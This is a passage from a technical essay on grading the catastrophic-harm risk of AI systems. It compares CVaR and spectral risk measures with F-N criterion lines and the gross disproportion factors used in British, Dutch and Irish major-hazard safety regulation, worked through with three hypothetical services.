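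Copying the 97.5% level would be a mistake when grading AI systems by their yearly harm. A bank has about 250 trading days a year, so roughly six of them fall in the worst 2.5%. For yearly losses, the same level refers to the worst year in forty. Services B and C have accidents less than once in forty years, so their scores of 4 are just their expected harm multiplied by 40.

### Weighting the whole distribution

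Losses below the cut affect CVaR only by determining where the cut falls. At 99%, service A and a service that kills exactly one person every year both have a CVaR of 1, although the second service's expected harm is ten times higher. A grader can deal with this by setting a separate limit on expected harm or by choosing a measure that gives some weight to every outcome.

Spectral risk measures do the latter. They are weighted averages of all the quantiles:

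ρ = ∫ φ(v) × VaR_v dv, with v running from 0 to 1

Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, use spectral risk measures to steer simulated vehicles around obstacles. They require the weights φ(v) to be non-negative, integrate to 1, and never fall as the quantile level v rises. The mean has a weight of 1 everywhere, while CVaR has a weight of 0 below p and 1/(1 − p) above it. VaR breaks the last condition because it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use the same family of measures to train language models.

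The simplest compromise is a mixture, (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR. Even a small w has a large effect, because CVaR can be up to 1/(1 − p) times the mean. With w = 0.01 and p = 99.9%, deaths in the worst 0.1% of years get a weight of about 11, and all other deaths get a weight of 0.99. Service A scores 0.11, B scores 1.10 and C scores 0.65. B therefore counts as about ten times as bad as A, although both have the same expected harm. A grader who finds that excessive can lower w.

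Other spectral measures raise the weight gradually as outcomes get worse. The Wang measure, one of Eom and Ersal's examples, uses the weight φ(v) = exp(γΦ⁻¹(v) − γ²/2), where Φ⁻¹(v) is the quantile of a standard normal distribution and γ sets the degree of caution. With γ = 1, service A scores 0.39, B scores 1.8 and C scores about 5.4. But accidents with more than 7,500 deaths, which have a yearly chance of about three in ten million, account for roughly two thirds of service C's score and only about a tenth of its expected harm.

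No one could check probabilities that small, and the Wang weights grow without limit near v = 1. Eom and Ersal cap such weights and add a correction that requires a known maximum loss, which service C doesn't have. For grading AI systems, a mixture of the mean and one or two CVaRs seems better, because its weights are bounded and anyone can read them off.

Every continuous spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. Service A's CVaR is no higher than B's or C's at any level, so no such measure can rate A as riskier than either of them. All spectral measures weight a loss by its rank among the possible outcomes, whereas a disutility function weights a loss by its size.

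### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR at level p is also the highest expected loss that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes within limits. The opponent may multiply any probability by at most 1/(1 − p), and the probabilities must still add up to 1.

At 99% the maximum factor is 100. The opponent can raise the probability of service B's accident from 0.001 to 0.1, which raises the mean to 10 deaths. Service A's accident has a probability of 0.1, so a factor of 10 makes it certain, and the mean cannot rise above 1 death. For service C, the opponent multiplies the probabilities of the worst 1% of years by 100 and sets the rest to zero.

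CVaR can serve people who distrust the estimates as well as people who care more about disasters. Someone who is neutral about disasters but thinks the accident probability could be 100 times too low could use CVaR at 99% as a cautious estimate of expected harm. This doesn't protect against accidents the analyst left off the list, because they are given a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. CVaR also doesn't correct an underestimate of the damage. If service B's accident would kill 1,000 people, every score in the table for service B is too low by a factor of ten.

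### Choosing the level

The usual levels are conventions, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. Rockafellar and Uryasev listed 90%, 95% and 99% as the common ones in 1999. The ranking of services B and C reverses near 99.95%, so a developer who could choose the level could also choose which service ranks better.

CVaR changes continuously with the level, which offers some protection because a small change in the level can't make the score jump. The score can still change a lot, as service B's does when it rises from 50 at 99.8% to 100 at 99.9%. It is safer to fix several levels before seeing the results and publish CVaR at each. If one system has the lower score at every level, the choice of level doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, readers can see where the order changes, as it does for B and C.

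The number of simulated years should also limit the choice of confidence level. With 10,000 simulated years, CVaR at 99.9% is the average loss over the ten worst years, and at 99.99% it is the loss in the single worst year.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A grader who relies on forecasts of harm will want to check them later. For forecasts of the mean, the grader can penalize each one by the square of its distance from the actual loss. Over many trials, a forecaster who reports the true mean will have the lowest average penalty. For VaR at level p, the grader can use a penalty of p for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 − p for each unit by which it falls short. Reporting the true VaR then gives the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a penalty exists. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable.

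A small example shows why. At 99%, service B has a CVaR of 10, and so does a service that kills exactly 10 people every year. A penalty that always made the true CVaR the best forecast would make 10 the best forecast for both. If a coin toss decides which service will run, the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties for the two services, so 10 must still be the best forecast. But the worst 1% of outcomes now consists of a 0.05% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.95% chance of 10, which gives a CVaR of 14.5. Therefore no penalty can make the true CVaR the best forecast in all three cases.

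Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel got around this in 2016 by scoring forecasts of VaR and CVaR together. The minimization formula helps explain why this works. When t equals VaR, CVaR is the ordinary mean of t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − p), and means are elicitable. But even with joint scoring, a thousand years of records contain only about one year from the tail at the 99.9% level, so bad forecasts could go unpenalized for a long time, however large the penalty.

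Banks have a simpler test for VaR, which is to count how often losses exceed it. At 99%, that should happen on two or three trading days a year. *In-depth introduction*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that regulators wanted to keep this test even as they proposed to replace VaR itself. Some people in the industry found this odd, because the regulators wanted to replace VaR to capture how bad the losses in the tail are, and counting exceedances only checks where the tail begins.

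Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo raised another statistical objection in 2010, that estimates of CVaR are less robust to outliers than estimates of VaR. Suppose an analyst has records of 1,000 years and estimates CVaR at 99% by averaging the ten worst. If someone types 10,000 deaths instead of 100 in one of those ten records, the estimate of CVaR rises by 990 deaths, while the estimate of VaR doesn't change.

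VaR clearly does better if the 10,000 deaths are a typing error. But if they really happened, VaR is useless for grading catastrophic harm, because its estimate is more stable only by ignoring them. The sensible course is to investigate the largest records one by one and report the CVaR with and without them.

### Plans that reverse

Ranking plans by CVaR can also favour one plan at the start of the year and a different one halfway through. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hospital will discover a serious fault in an AI system it depends on. If it does, it can switch the system off, causing disruption that will kill 10 people, or keep it running during repairs, with a 5% chance of an accident that kills 100.

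At the start of the year, the worst 1% of outcomes are exactly those in which the fault appears. CVaR at 99% is therefore 10 deaths for switching off and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for running on, so the hospital plans to keep the system running if the fault appears. Once it does, CVaR is calculated over the worst 1% of what can still happen, and the figure for running on jumps to 100. The figure for switching off is still 10, so the hospital abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for the fault. The mean favours running on both times, with 0.05 expected deaths against 0.1 for switching off before the fault appears, and 5 against 10 afterwards.

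The hospital could commit to its original plan, but few managers would keep a system running when their own risk measure is now 100. It could instead calculate CVaR backwards, first working out the CVaR of each option after a fault, then using those figures as the losses when calculating CVaR at the start of the year. This gives 100 for running on and 10 for switching off, so the hospital plans to switch off and has no reason to change its mind. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) discusses how to extend CVaR to several periods and describes special cases that allow this step-by-step calculation.

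Calculating backwards makes decisions consistent but much more cautious. It takes the worst 1% of the worst 1%, so continuing to run the system scores 100 deaths at the start of the year, although the chance of that accident is only one in 2,000. With monthly reviews, repeating the calculation twelve times at 99% could let extremely unlikely sequences of events dominate the score. A regulator who grades a system once a year can avoid this by using ordinary CVaR, but an operator who makes decisions during the year needs to decide in advance which calculation to use for them.

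## F-N criterion lines in major-hazard regulation

Regulators of chemical plants and dams usually use the whole exceedance curve, whereas CVaR reduces its tail to one number. They measure harm in deaths, so they plot an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. They draw a criterion line on the same graph to show the highest frequency they will tolerate at each N.

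The idea of a criterion line came from nuclear power. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed plotting the frequency of each possible reactor accident against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, and drawing a limit line that allowed larger releases only at lower frequencies.

Chemical regulators later applied the same idea to deaths. Britain's best-known limit goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recounts that Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents. After some improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable, and HSE based its limit on that judgement. The limit therefore rests on a political decision about one place, not on a calculation from the value of the lives at stake or the cost of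 saving them.

*Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, a paper on dam safety, reports that F-N charts are now the most common criteria for large accidents among authorities that use risk estimates to make decisions about dams. The US Bureau of Reclamation instead uses f-N charts, which plot the frequency (f) of each event rather than the combined frequency (F) of all events that kill at least N people.

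### Three regions of risk

A criterion line usually comes with a second, lower line, and the two divide the graph into three regions. Above the upper line, the risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Below the lower line, the risk is broadly acceptable, and following established good practice is normally enough. Between the lines, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the operator has taken every safety measure except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

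HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People put up with a tolerable risk because they want the benefits and trust that someone is controlling it properly.

The framework began with nuclear power stations in 1988, and HSE later extended it to other industries. The upper boundary for the risk to one person is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both.

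Limits on individual risk don't control the total number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical failure. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, we would expect one death per century. If it sells 10 million, we would expect 100 deaths a year, although each car is just as safe. Limits on individual risk also can't distinguish 100 separate deaths from 100 deaths in one explosion, a problem that F-N lines address.

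### Testing a curve against a line

The usual formula for a criterion line is

F = C / N^s

where C is the permitted frequency of accidents with one or more deaths, and s is the slope. On logarithmic scales the line is straight. If s is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If s is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse. The regulator can also cut the line off at a chosen probability or death toll.

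A system passes if its curve is on or below the line at every N. To measure how badly a system fails, we can divide the height of the curve by the height of the line at each N and take the largest ratio:

v = max over N of F(N) × N^s / C

A system with a score of 1 is just tolerable, while one with a score of 10 would need its accidents to be ten times rarer to reach that level.

There is little evidence for the public aversion to large accidents that regulators use to justify slopes above 1. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (O'Donnell, 2009) describes a literature review for HSE that found little sign that people object more strongly to an accident just because it kills many people at once. Dread, blame and what the accident suggests about future dangers seemed to matter more. Most of the opinion HSE gathered was against building an aversion to scale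 into the numbers. Public opinion is therefore a weak reason for choosing a slope of 2, though there could still be practical reasons, for example if hospitals can treat ten casualties a week but not 500 in one night.

### Limits in Britain, the Netherlands and Ireland

HSE's published limit is a single point. HSE proposes to regard the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It describes its criteria as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense". It says they apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

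Inspectors of chemical sites needed more than one point, so HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations) assumed a line of slope 1 through the published point and a second line about 100 times below it. It called the region above the upper line "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable. HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions when the only concern was the risk of large accidents. In the short term, HSE asked operators to make improvements voluntarily where the cost was low or reasonable.

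HSE has since withdrawn that guidance. *Reducing risks, protecting people* is now in the National Archives, and in June 2025 HSE said that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

The binding duty in Britain comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act. HSE explains that the Act requires whoever creates a risk to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". A site that meets the F-N limit still has this duty. The limit also has some practical force. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that the criteria are not in law, but that chemical sites with their own criteria usually have to show these are at least as strict as HSE's.

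The Dutch line for hazardous installations was 0.001/N², starting at 10 deaths. Authorities had to give reasons for accepting a risk, whether it was above or below the line. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials, states that the line was an orienting value with no hard legal force, and that municipalities had some freedom in how to use it. The hard limit was on individual risk. Homes and other vulnerable buildings were not allowed where an unprotected person's yearly chance of death would exceed one in a million.

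Dutch law then moved away from the F-N test. The Environment Act took effect on 1 January 2024, with its detailed rules in Overheid.nl's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024). NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that the Act keeps the individual-risk test but replaces the group-risk test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. These areas are zones around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people indoors. A municipal text in the Gemeenteblad (2026) still defines group risk as the yearly chance that at least 10 people die.

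Oil and gas companies in Ireland have a legal duty to reduce every risk to a level that is ALARP, under the Commission for Energy Regulation's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* (2013). The document also sets upper and lower F-N limits for members of the public, excluding workers. It describes these limits as advisory but says the regulator will expect companies to follow them.

None of these three countries made the F-N line itself a hard legal limit. The units also differ:

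| Limit | What it restricts | Unit | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, HSE | 50 or more deaths, at most 1 in 5,000 a year | One major industrial activity | Guideline |
| Netherlands, before 2024 | 0.001/N² from 10 deaths up | One facility | Orienting value |
| Netherlands, flood-defence committee | Mean plus three standard deviations of yearly deaths | The whole country, for one type of activity | Proposal |
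| Ireland, oil and gas | Upper and lower F-N limits for the public | Petroleum activities | Advisory, under a binding ALARP duty |

### The three services on two lines

The British point gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the line of slope 1 through it is 0.01/N. Services A, B and C have at most one accident a year, so their exceedance curves are also their F-N curves.

Service A has a frequency of 0.1 at one death, where the line is at 0.01, so its score is 10. Service B has a frequency of 0.001 at 100 deaths, where the line is at 0.0001, so its score is also 10. If all of a system's accidents are the same size, its score on a slope-1 line is its expected harm divided by C.

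Service C has the same expected harm but scores only 2. Its curve is 0.02 × N^−1.25, so its ratio to the line is 2 × N^−0.25, which is highest at one death, where it equals 2. The curve meets the line at 16 deaths and is below it for larger numbers.

| Test | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point only | Passes | 5 times over | Passes, at 75% of the limit |
| 0.01/N | 10 times over | 10 times over | 2 times over |
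| 0.001/N² from 10 deaths up | Passes | 10,000 times over | Excess has no upper limit |

Services A and C pass at the point HSE published but fail on the line its inspectors drew through it. Assuming that the line has a slope of 1 and extends down to a single death therefore changes the verdict on two of the three services.

Service A passes the Dutch criterion because its accidents never kill as many as 10 people. A service that killed nine people every month would also pass. Catching steady small-scale harm therefore requires other rules, such as the limit on individual risk.

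Service B's frequency of 0.001 at 100 deaths is 10,000 times the Dutch limit of one in ten million. For service C, the ratio of curve to line is 20 × N^0.75, which is about 110 at 10 deaths, 630 at 100 and 3,600 at 1,000. It passes service B's 10,000 at about 4,000 deaths. Even if service C's accidents were a million times rarer, its curve would still cross the line at about 1.8 million deaths. A curve eventually exceeds the line, however rare the accidents are, whenever its tail index α is below the line's slope s and losses have no maximum.

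A regulator can grade such a system by cutting the line off at some death toll, but then the cut-off determines the score. Service C is over the line by a factor of 3,600 if the cut-off is 1,000 deaths, and by a factor of about 112,000 if it is 100,000 deaths.

The slope also reverses the ranking of the three services. Service C is the best on the British line and the worst on the Dutch one.

### Evans and Verlander's critique

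In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue on statistical grounds that F-N criteria, whatever the slope of the line, are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would prefer regulators to minimize expected disutility, which is the average harm when each accident is scored by how bad it is.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because only the largest ratio of curve to line counts. Suppose service B also began to have single-death accidents in 9.9% of years. Its expected harm would almost double, from 0.1 to 0.199 deaths a year. Its curve would rise to 0.1 at one death, ten times the British line. But the curve was already ten times the line at 100 deaths, so the score would still be 10. An operator who then spent millions on preventing the small accidents would not improve the score.

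The score can be just as insensitive to the tail, which seems odd for a test designed for disasters. As service C's tail index rises across the earlier range, from 1.05 to 1.45, its expected harm falls from 0.42 to 0.06 deaths a year. Yet its score on the line 0.01/N stays at exactly 2, because its worst ratio is always at one death.

The charge of inconsistency concerns what happens when we combine systems. If two systems are each just tolerable, then the two together should also be just tolerable when measured against their combined allowance. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample with the line 1/N:

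- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100 people. Its score is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The allowance for both together is 1/N + 1/N = 2/N. At 10 deaths, the combined frequency is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, and the ratio is 0.11 × 10/2 = 0.55. At 100 deaths, the ratio is 0.01 × 100/2 = 0.5. The combined score is therefore 0.55, although neither system has become safer.

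The score falls because each system uses up its allowance at a different death toll. System 1 has no accidents with 100 deaths, so at that point system 2 can use system 1's share as well as its own. If both systems had accidents of the same size, the combined score would be 1.

The same effect can let two systems that fail separately pass together. Suppose the systems have 0.18 and 0.018 accidents a year. Each scores 1.8 and fails on its own, but together they score 0.99 and pass. A limit on expected harm doesn't have this problem. If each system is exactly at a limit of 1 death a year, the pair has 2 deaths a year against a limit of 2.

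Evans and Verlander call the test incoherent because it can give conflicting verdicts on the same risk when the risk is described differently. CVaR is coherent in a different sense, which includes subadditivity. The test is subadditive in this example, since with the line left at 1/N the combined score is 1.1, well below the sum of the separate scores. But a regulator who judged the pair by that line would fail it, and one who doubled the line would pass it easily. Consistency requires a score of 1, which neither line gives.

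### How much harm fits under one line

Two systems can both be just tolerable and have very different expected harms. *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj's presentation to engineers, compares systems whose curves just touch the line 0.01/N. Expected harm is at most 0.01 deaths a year if all of a system's accidents have the same death toll, but can be 0.075 if its curve touches the line at every whole number.

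To get the second figure, we add up the height of the curve at each number of deaths:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

This sum stops at 1,000 deaths. If the maximum toll is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, the sum is 0.23 deaths a year. Each tenfold increase in the maximum toll adds about 0.023, so with no maximum the sum would be infinite, and a system with infinite expected harm could pass the test at every N. That can't happen in practice because the number of people is finite, but we still can't tell from the line alone how much harm the regulator has agreed to.

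Service C is between Høj's two cases. If its accidents were half as frequent, its F-N curve would just touch the criterion line, and its expected harm would be 0.05 deaths a year. Services A and B would have to reduce their expected harm to 0.01 deaths a year. The test therefore allows five times as much expected harm from Service C, which has no upper limit on its death toll.

Steeper lines limit total expected harm more tightly. A curve that follows the Dutch line from 10 deaths upwards has an expected harm of about 0.0002 deaths a year from accidents that kill 10 or more, however far it extends. But with steeper lines, the expected harm a site can have also varies more with the size of its accidents. Under the Dutch line, a site whose accidents all kill 10 people could have an expected harm of 0.0001 deaths a year, while one whose accidents all kill 1,000 could have only 0.000001.

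HSE eventually gave its own inspectors a limit on the mean. The COMAH guidance notes that research had questioned the use of scale aversion, and it makes potential loss of life (expected deaths per year) the preferred measure for judging sites. It converts the slope-1 line into an upper boundary of 75,000. The guidance gives no unit, but if the figure is in millionths of a death per year, it equals the 0.075 that Høj calculated. Services A, B and C would then all exceed the boundary by a third, whatever the shape of their curves.

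This conversion loosens the limit for sites whose accidents are all about the same size. It sets everyone's limit at the largest expected harm that a curve under the line can have, counting accidents of up to 1,000 deaths. Service B could pass with a 0.00075 yearly chance of killing 100 people, although the original line allows only 0.0001.

### The case for using the lines as a guide

Regulators who use F-N lines mostly defend them as a first check. HSE admits the method has drawbacks but calls it helpful "in the absence of much else" if people use it sensibly. O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, uses three lines on a graph to divide risks into four bands. A planner would first look at where a site's curve falls among these bands. If the curve were far above the top line, HSE would firmly advise against building more homes nearby.

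The British point seems to have worked reasonably well as a filter. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded it, which gave HSE a manageable list to examine more closely. Inspectors don't need a perfectly consistent score for this purpose. Frequency estimates for rare accidents are often so uncertain that the gap between 0.55 and 1 hardly matters.

The defenders also argue that an F-N curve, unlike an average, shows whether a site's expected deaths come mainly from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, and so where to look for improvements. Service A, for instance, needs fewer everyday mistakes, while service B needs protection against one catastrophic failure. HSE adds that the curves allow comparisons between man-made accidents and natural disasters.

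This is a good argument for publishing the curve, but Evans and Verlander were criticizing the criterion line. We can draw an F-N curve, learn from its shape and decide by another rule. The argument works best where an expert looks at the graph and can overrule the line. A pass/fail certificate lacks that safeguard, and a developer who knows where the line is can design a system to fit under it.

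There is also some evidence that the curves convey risk less clearly than their defenders hope. O'Donnell lists them as the generally accepted best way to present the risk of large accidents. But a Dutch evaluation of group risk policy concluded that the concept and its curve didn't match how officials and citizens thought about danger, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. Safety also tended to come up too late in planning, when little could still be changed. Attention areas are easier to understand because they are zones on a map. Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a government note to the Dutch Senate, says that these areas should let local authorities weigh safety openly at the start of a project.

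The map leaves out much of what the F-N curve showed. In the 2020 version of the rules, the edge of an attention area depended on the farthest-reaching deadly accident expected more than once in a billion years, so two sites could have identical zones even if one had accidents a thousand times as often. The zone doesn't show how many people live inside it, so officials have to consider that separately.

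### Splitting and merging installations

An F-N limit applies to a unit, such as a tank or a site, and the choice of unit can change whether the limit is met without changing the danger. Suppose a company has ten identical chemical tanks, each with a 0.0001 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 100 people. Assessed separately, each tank is exactly on the line 0.01/N. If they count as one site, the frequency is about 0.001 per year, which is ten times the limit. O'Donnell calls splitting up a risk in this way "salami slicing".

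HSE tries to prevent this through its definition of a single major industrial activity. All the chemical units that one company controls in one location count as one activity, as does everything within a site boundary. A cross-country pipeline also counts as one activity, as does a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This definition stops the simplest evasion, but a company could perhaps still lower its score by selling half its tanks to another firm and putting a site boundary between the two halves.

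An operator can also divide the victims of a single accident among separately registered services. Suppose service B's accident comes from one flaw that kills 10 people in each of ten regions at the same time, and the company registers a separate service in each region. Every regional service then has a 0.001 yearly chance of killing 10 people, which is exactly on the British line. Each is 100 times over the Dutch line, compared with 10,000 times for the undivided service. With 100 regions and one death in each, the accident would still kill 100 people at once, but every service would be at a tenth of the British limit and the Dutch line wouldn't apply.

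A steeper slope rewards this kind of splitting more. Dividing the victims among k units divides the score by k on a line of slope 1 and by k² on a line of slope 2, as long as each unit still has enough deaths for the line to apply. A regulator that chose a steep slope out of concern about disasters would therefore give companies a stronger incentive to hide potential disasters by splitting them among units.

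Similar problems arise even when nobody is trying to cheat. The Dutch calculated group risk for pipelines and transport routes per kilometre, while HSE treats a pipeline as a whole, so the results must be converted before they can be compared. New housing near a plant can also raise the possible death toll gradually. O'Donnell notes that HSE's advice on a proposed development took no account of how many people already lived nearby. Planners could therefore approve ten estates that each looked acceptable and end up with a population they would not have approved all at once.

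Limits per site also don't restrict the national total. When ministers found the risk at Canvey just tolerable, they were judging only that area. If all 1,400 British sites were exactly at HSE's point, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

One solution is to start with a national limit and divide it among the sites. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed such a limit:

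E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year nationwide from one type of activity, and σ(N) is the standard deviation. The committee suggested k = 3 as the degree of risk aversion. The factor β is larger for activities that people choose, such as mountain climbing, and smaller for dangers that others impose on them.

The limit for a single site follows in a few steps. Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a small yearly probability P of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is about n × √(M × P). The mean is much smaller for rare, large accidents, so we can ignore it. The condition is then 3 × n × √(M × P) ≤ 100β, which gives

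P ≤ (100β/3)² / (M × n²)

For β = 0.03 and M = 1,000, this is 0.001/n², which, as TU Delft points out, matches the Dutch line for chemical installations. The slope of 2 comes from the standard deviation, so deriving the line doesn't require asking how much worse people find a large accident than a small one. The derivation doesn't work for service C, whose variance is infinite. Service C would exceed any national limit of this kind, however rare its accidents were.

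The formula also implies that the limit should tighten as an industry grows. If the number of sites doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, C has to fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 to keep the national risk the same, whereas a fixed line would let that risk double. The regulator therefore has to count the sites and keep updating the limit, which would annoy operators whose plants hadn't changed. Even then, a company could make the limit easier to meet by splitting a site. Dividing one site into two equal parts halves the frequency at each but lowers the limit for all sites by only about 0.1%.

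Engineers often assess one accident scenario at a time, although the limit covers the whole site. Stanley and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that makes the limit for each scenario ten times stricter, on the assumption that the site has about ten similar scenarios. For an existing plant, they suggest starting in the middle of the ALARP region, at one accident causing a single death in 1,000 years, and then reducing this to one in 10,000 years for each scenario. They admit that the rule is very generic. A plant with 50 such scenarios could meet the target for each one and still have five times the intended total risk.

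## Disproportion factors and extra weight for large accidents

Expected disutility, the measure Evans and Verlander prefer, still sums probability times loss, but it changes the weights so that a death in a large accident can count for more than a death in a small one. British safety law changes the weights in another way. It can require an operator to adopt a safety measure even if the measure costs several times as much as the expected harm it would prevent.

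### Edwards v National Coal Board

The rule goes back to 1949, when the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner in a collapse on an underground road. The mine's owner had a duty to secure the road's roof and sides if this was reasonably practicable. As HSE explains to its inspectors, Lord Justice Asquith imagined weighing the risk against the owner's sacrifice of money, time or trouble. The owner could leave the risk alone only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

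UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. An operator can refuse a measure if

cost / benefit > D

where D is the disproportion factor. The benefit is the reduction in expected harm, converted into money. With D = 1 this is an ordinary cost-benefit test, and a larger D tilts it towards safety. The cost includes any production the operator loses because of the measure, minus any savings it brings. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant, because HSE holds all companies to the same standard.

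Most safety decisions are made without this calculation. Inspectors first check whether the operator follows established good practice, and HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for refusing a measure. The calculation matters more when a technology is too new to have recognized good practice.

### Values from 1 to 10

The courts have never said how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. The best-known numbers come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* attributes them to John Locke, a former head of HSE. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher.

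Other British documents give similar numbers but differ on whether 10 is a minimum or a maximum. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers chemical plants and other major hazards, sets D at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for risks that are almost broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites suggests 10 as a maximum and says that how D rises between the two ends is "still unclear". None of these documents derives its numbers from evidence about how much people value safety.

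A large D can also be a margin for error. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true accident rate is ten times the estimate, a measure that costs ten times its estimated benefit breaks even. Someone could therefore support D = 10 without thinking that some deaths are worse than others. On this reasoning, service B should have a larger D than service A, because a few decades of records would be enough to estimate A's accident rate but probably not B's.

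The legal test may change. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court, *Quantum v Baker*, which called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. Lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review led by John Fingleton. The review found that nuclear regulators in practice use a D of 10 at the level where risk becomes unacceptable and 1 where it becomes broadly acceptable. It recommended a new test of what is "proportionate", which would consider how many people an accident could harm and whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity.

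In March 2026 the UK government promised legislation to clarify what proportionality means. It planned to consult industry and trade unions that summer and said the options it pursued must not reduce protection for workers or the public. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) points out that dropping the gross disproportion test could affect every high-hazard industry under the Health and Safety at Work Act, because the test isn't specific to nuclear power.

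### What a constant D does to the budget

Suppose a safety measure would halve service B's accident rate, from 0.001 to 0.0005 a year. It would avert 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 deaths a year. At an illustrative £2 million per death averted, that reduction is worth £100,000 a year. With D = 3, the operator would have to spend up to £300,000 a year on the measure, and with D = 10, up to £1 million.

Halving the accident rate of service A or C would also avert 0.05 deaths a year, so the limits would be the same. A constant D only raises the value placed on averting a death. Using D = 3 with a value of £2 million gives the same answers as an ordinary cost-benefit test with a value of £6 million. The regulator becomes stricter about all accidents but gives no extra weight to disasters.

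For a measure with a single upfront cost, the analyst has to add up benefits over many years. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5%, because it expects people to value safety more as they get richer. At 1.5%, a benefit of £100,000 a year for 20 years is worth about £1.7 million today, compared with £1.4 million at 3.5%. With D = 3, the operator would have to pay up to about £5.2 million for the measure.

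The rule can require even more spending when there are several options. HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects the operator to choose the safest one whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Say one measure would cut service B's accident rate by 50% for £50,000 a year, and another would cut it by 60% for £280,000. The second measure's benefit is worth £120,000 a year, so its ratio of cost to benefit is 2.3, and with D = 3 the operator must choose it. But compared with the first measure, it costs an extra £230,000 for an extra benefit of £20,000, a ratio of 11.5. A regulator that wants D to limit each increase in spending would have to compare each option with the next cheaper one.

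Using different values of D at different sites can also mean that the same money averts fewer deaths. At £2 million per death, a site with D = 10 must spend up to £20 million to avert one death, while a site with D = 2 can refuse any measure that costs more than £4 million per death. Moving £20 million from the first site to the second could avert almost five deaths instead of one. The usual defence is that people at the first site face more danger, and it seems unfair to leave them in danger because safety is cheaper elsewhere.

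### Making D rise with the size of the accident

HSE believes that D should rise with the risk, but "risk" can mean the danger to each person or the number of people who could die together. Suppose services A and B each have 10,000 users, and each service gives every one of its users a 1-in-100,000 chance of death per year. If D depends only on individual risk, it will be the same for both services, even if a single accident could kill many more people at one than at the other.

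D has to depend on the death toll to give large accidents more weight. Goose's 2006 method for chemical sites calculates D from the expected number of deaths a year, the average toll of an accident, and how far the worst possible toll exceeds the average.

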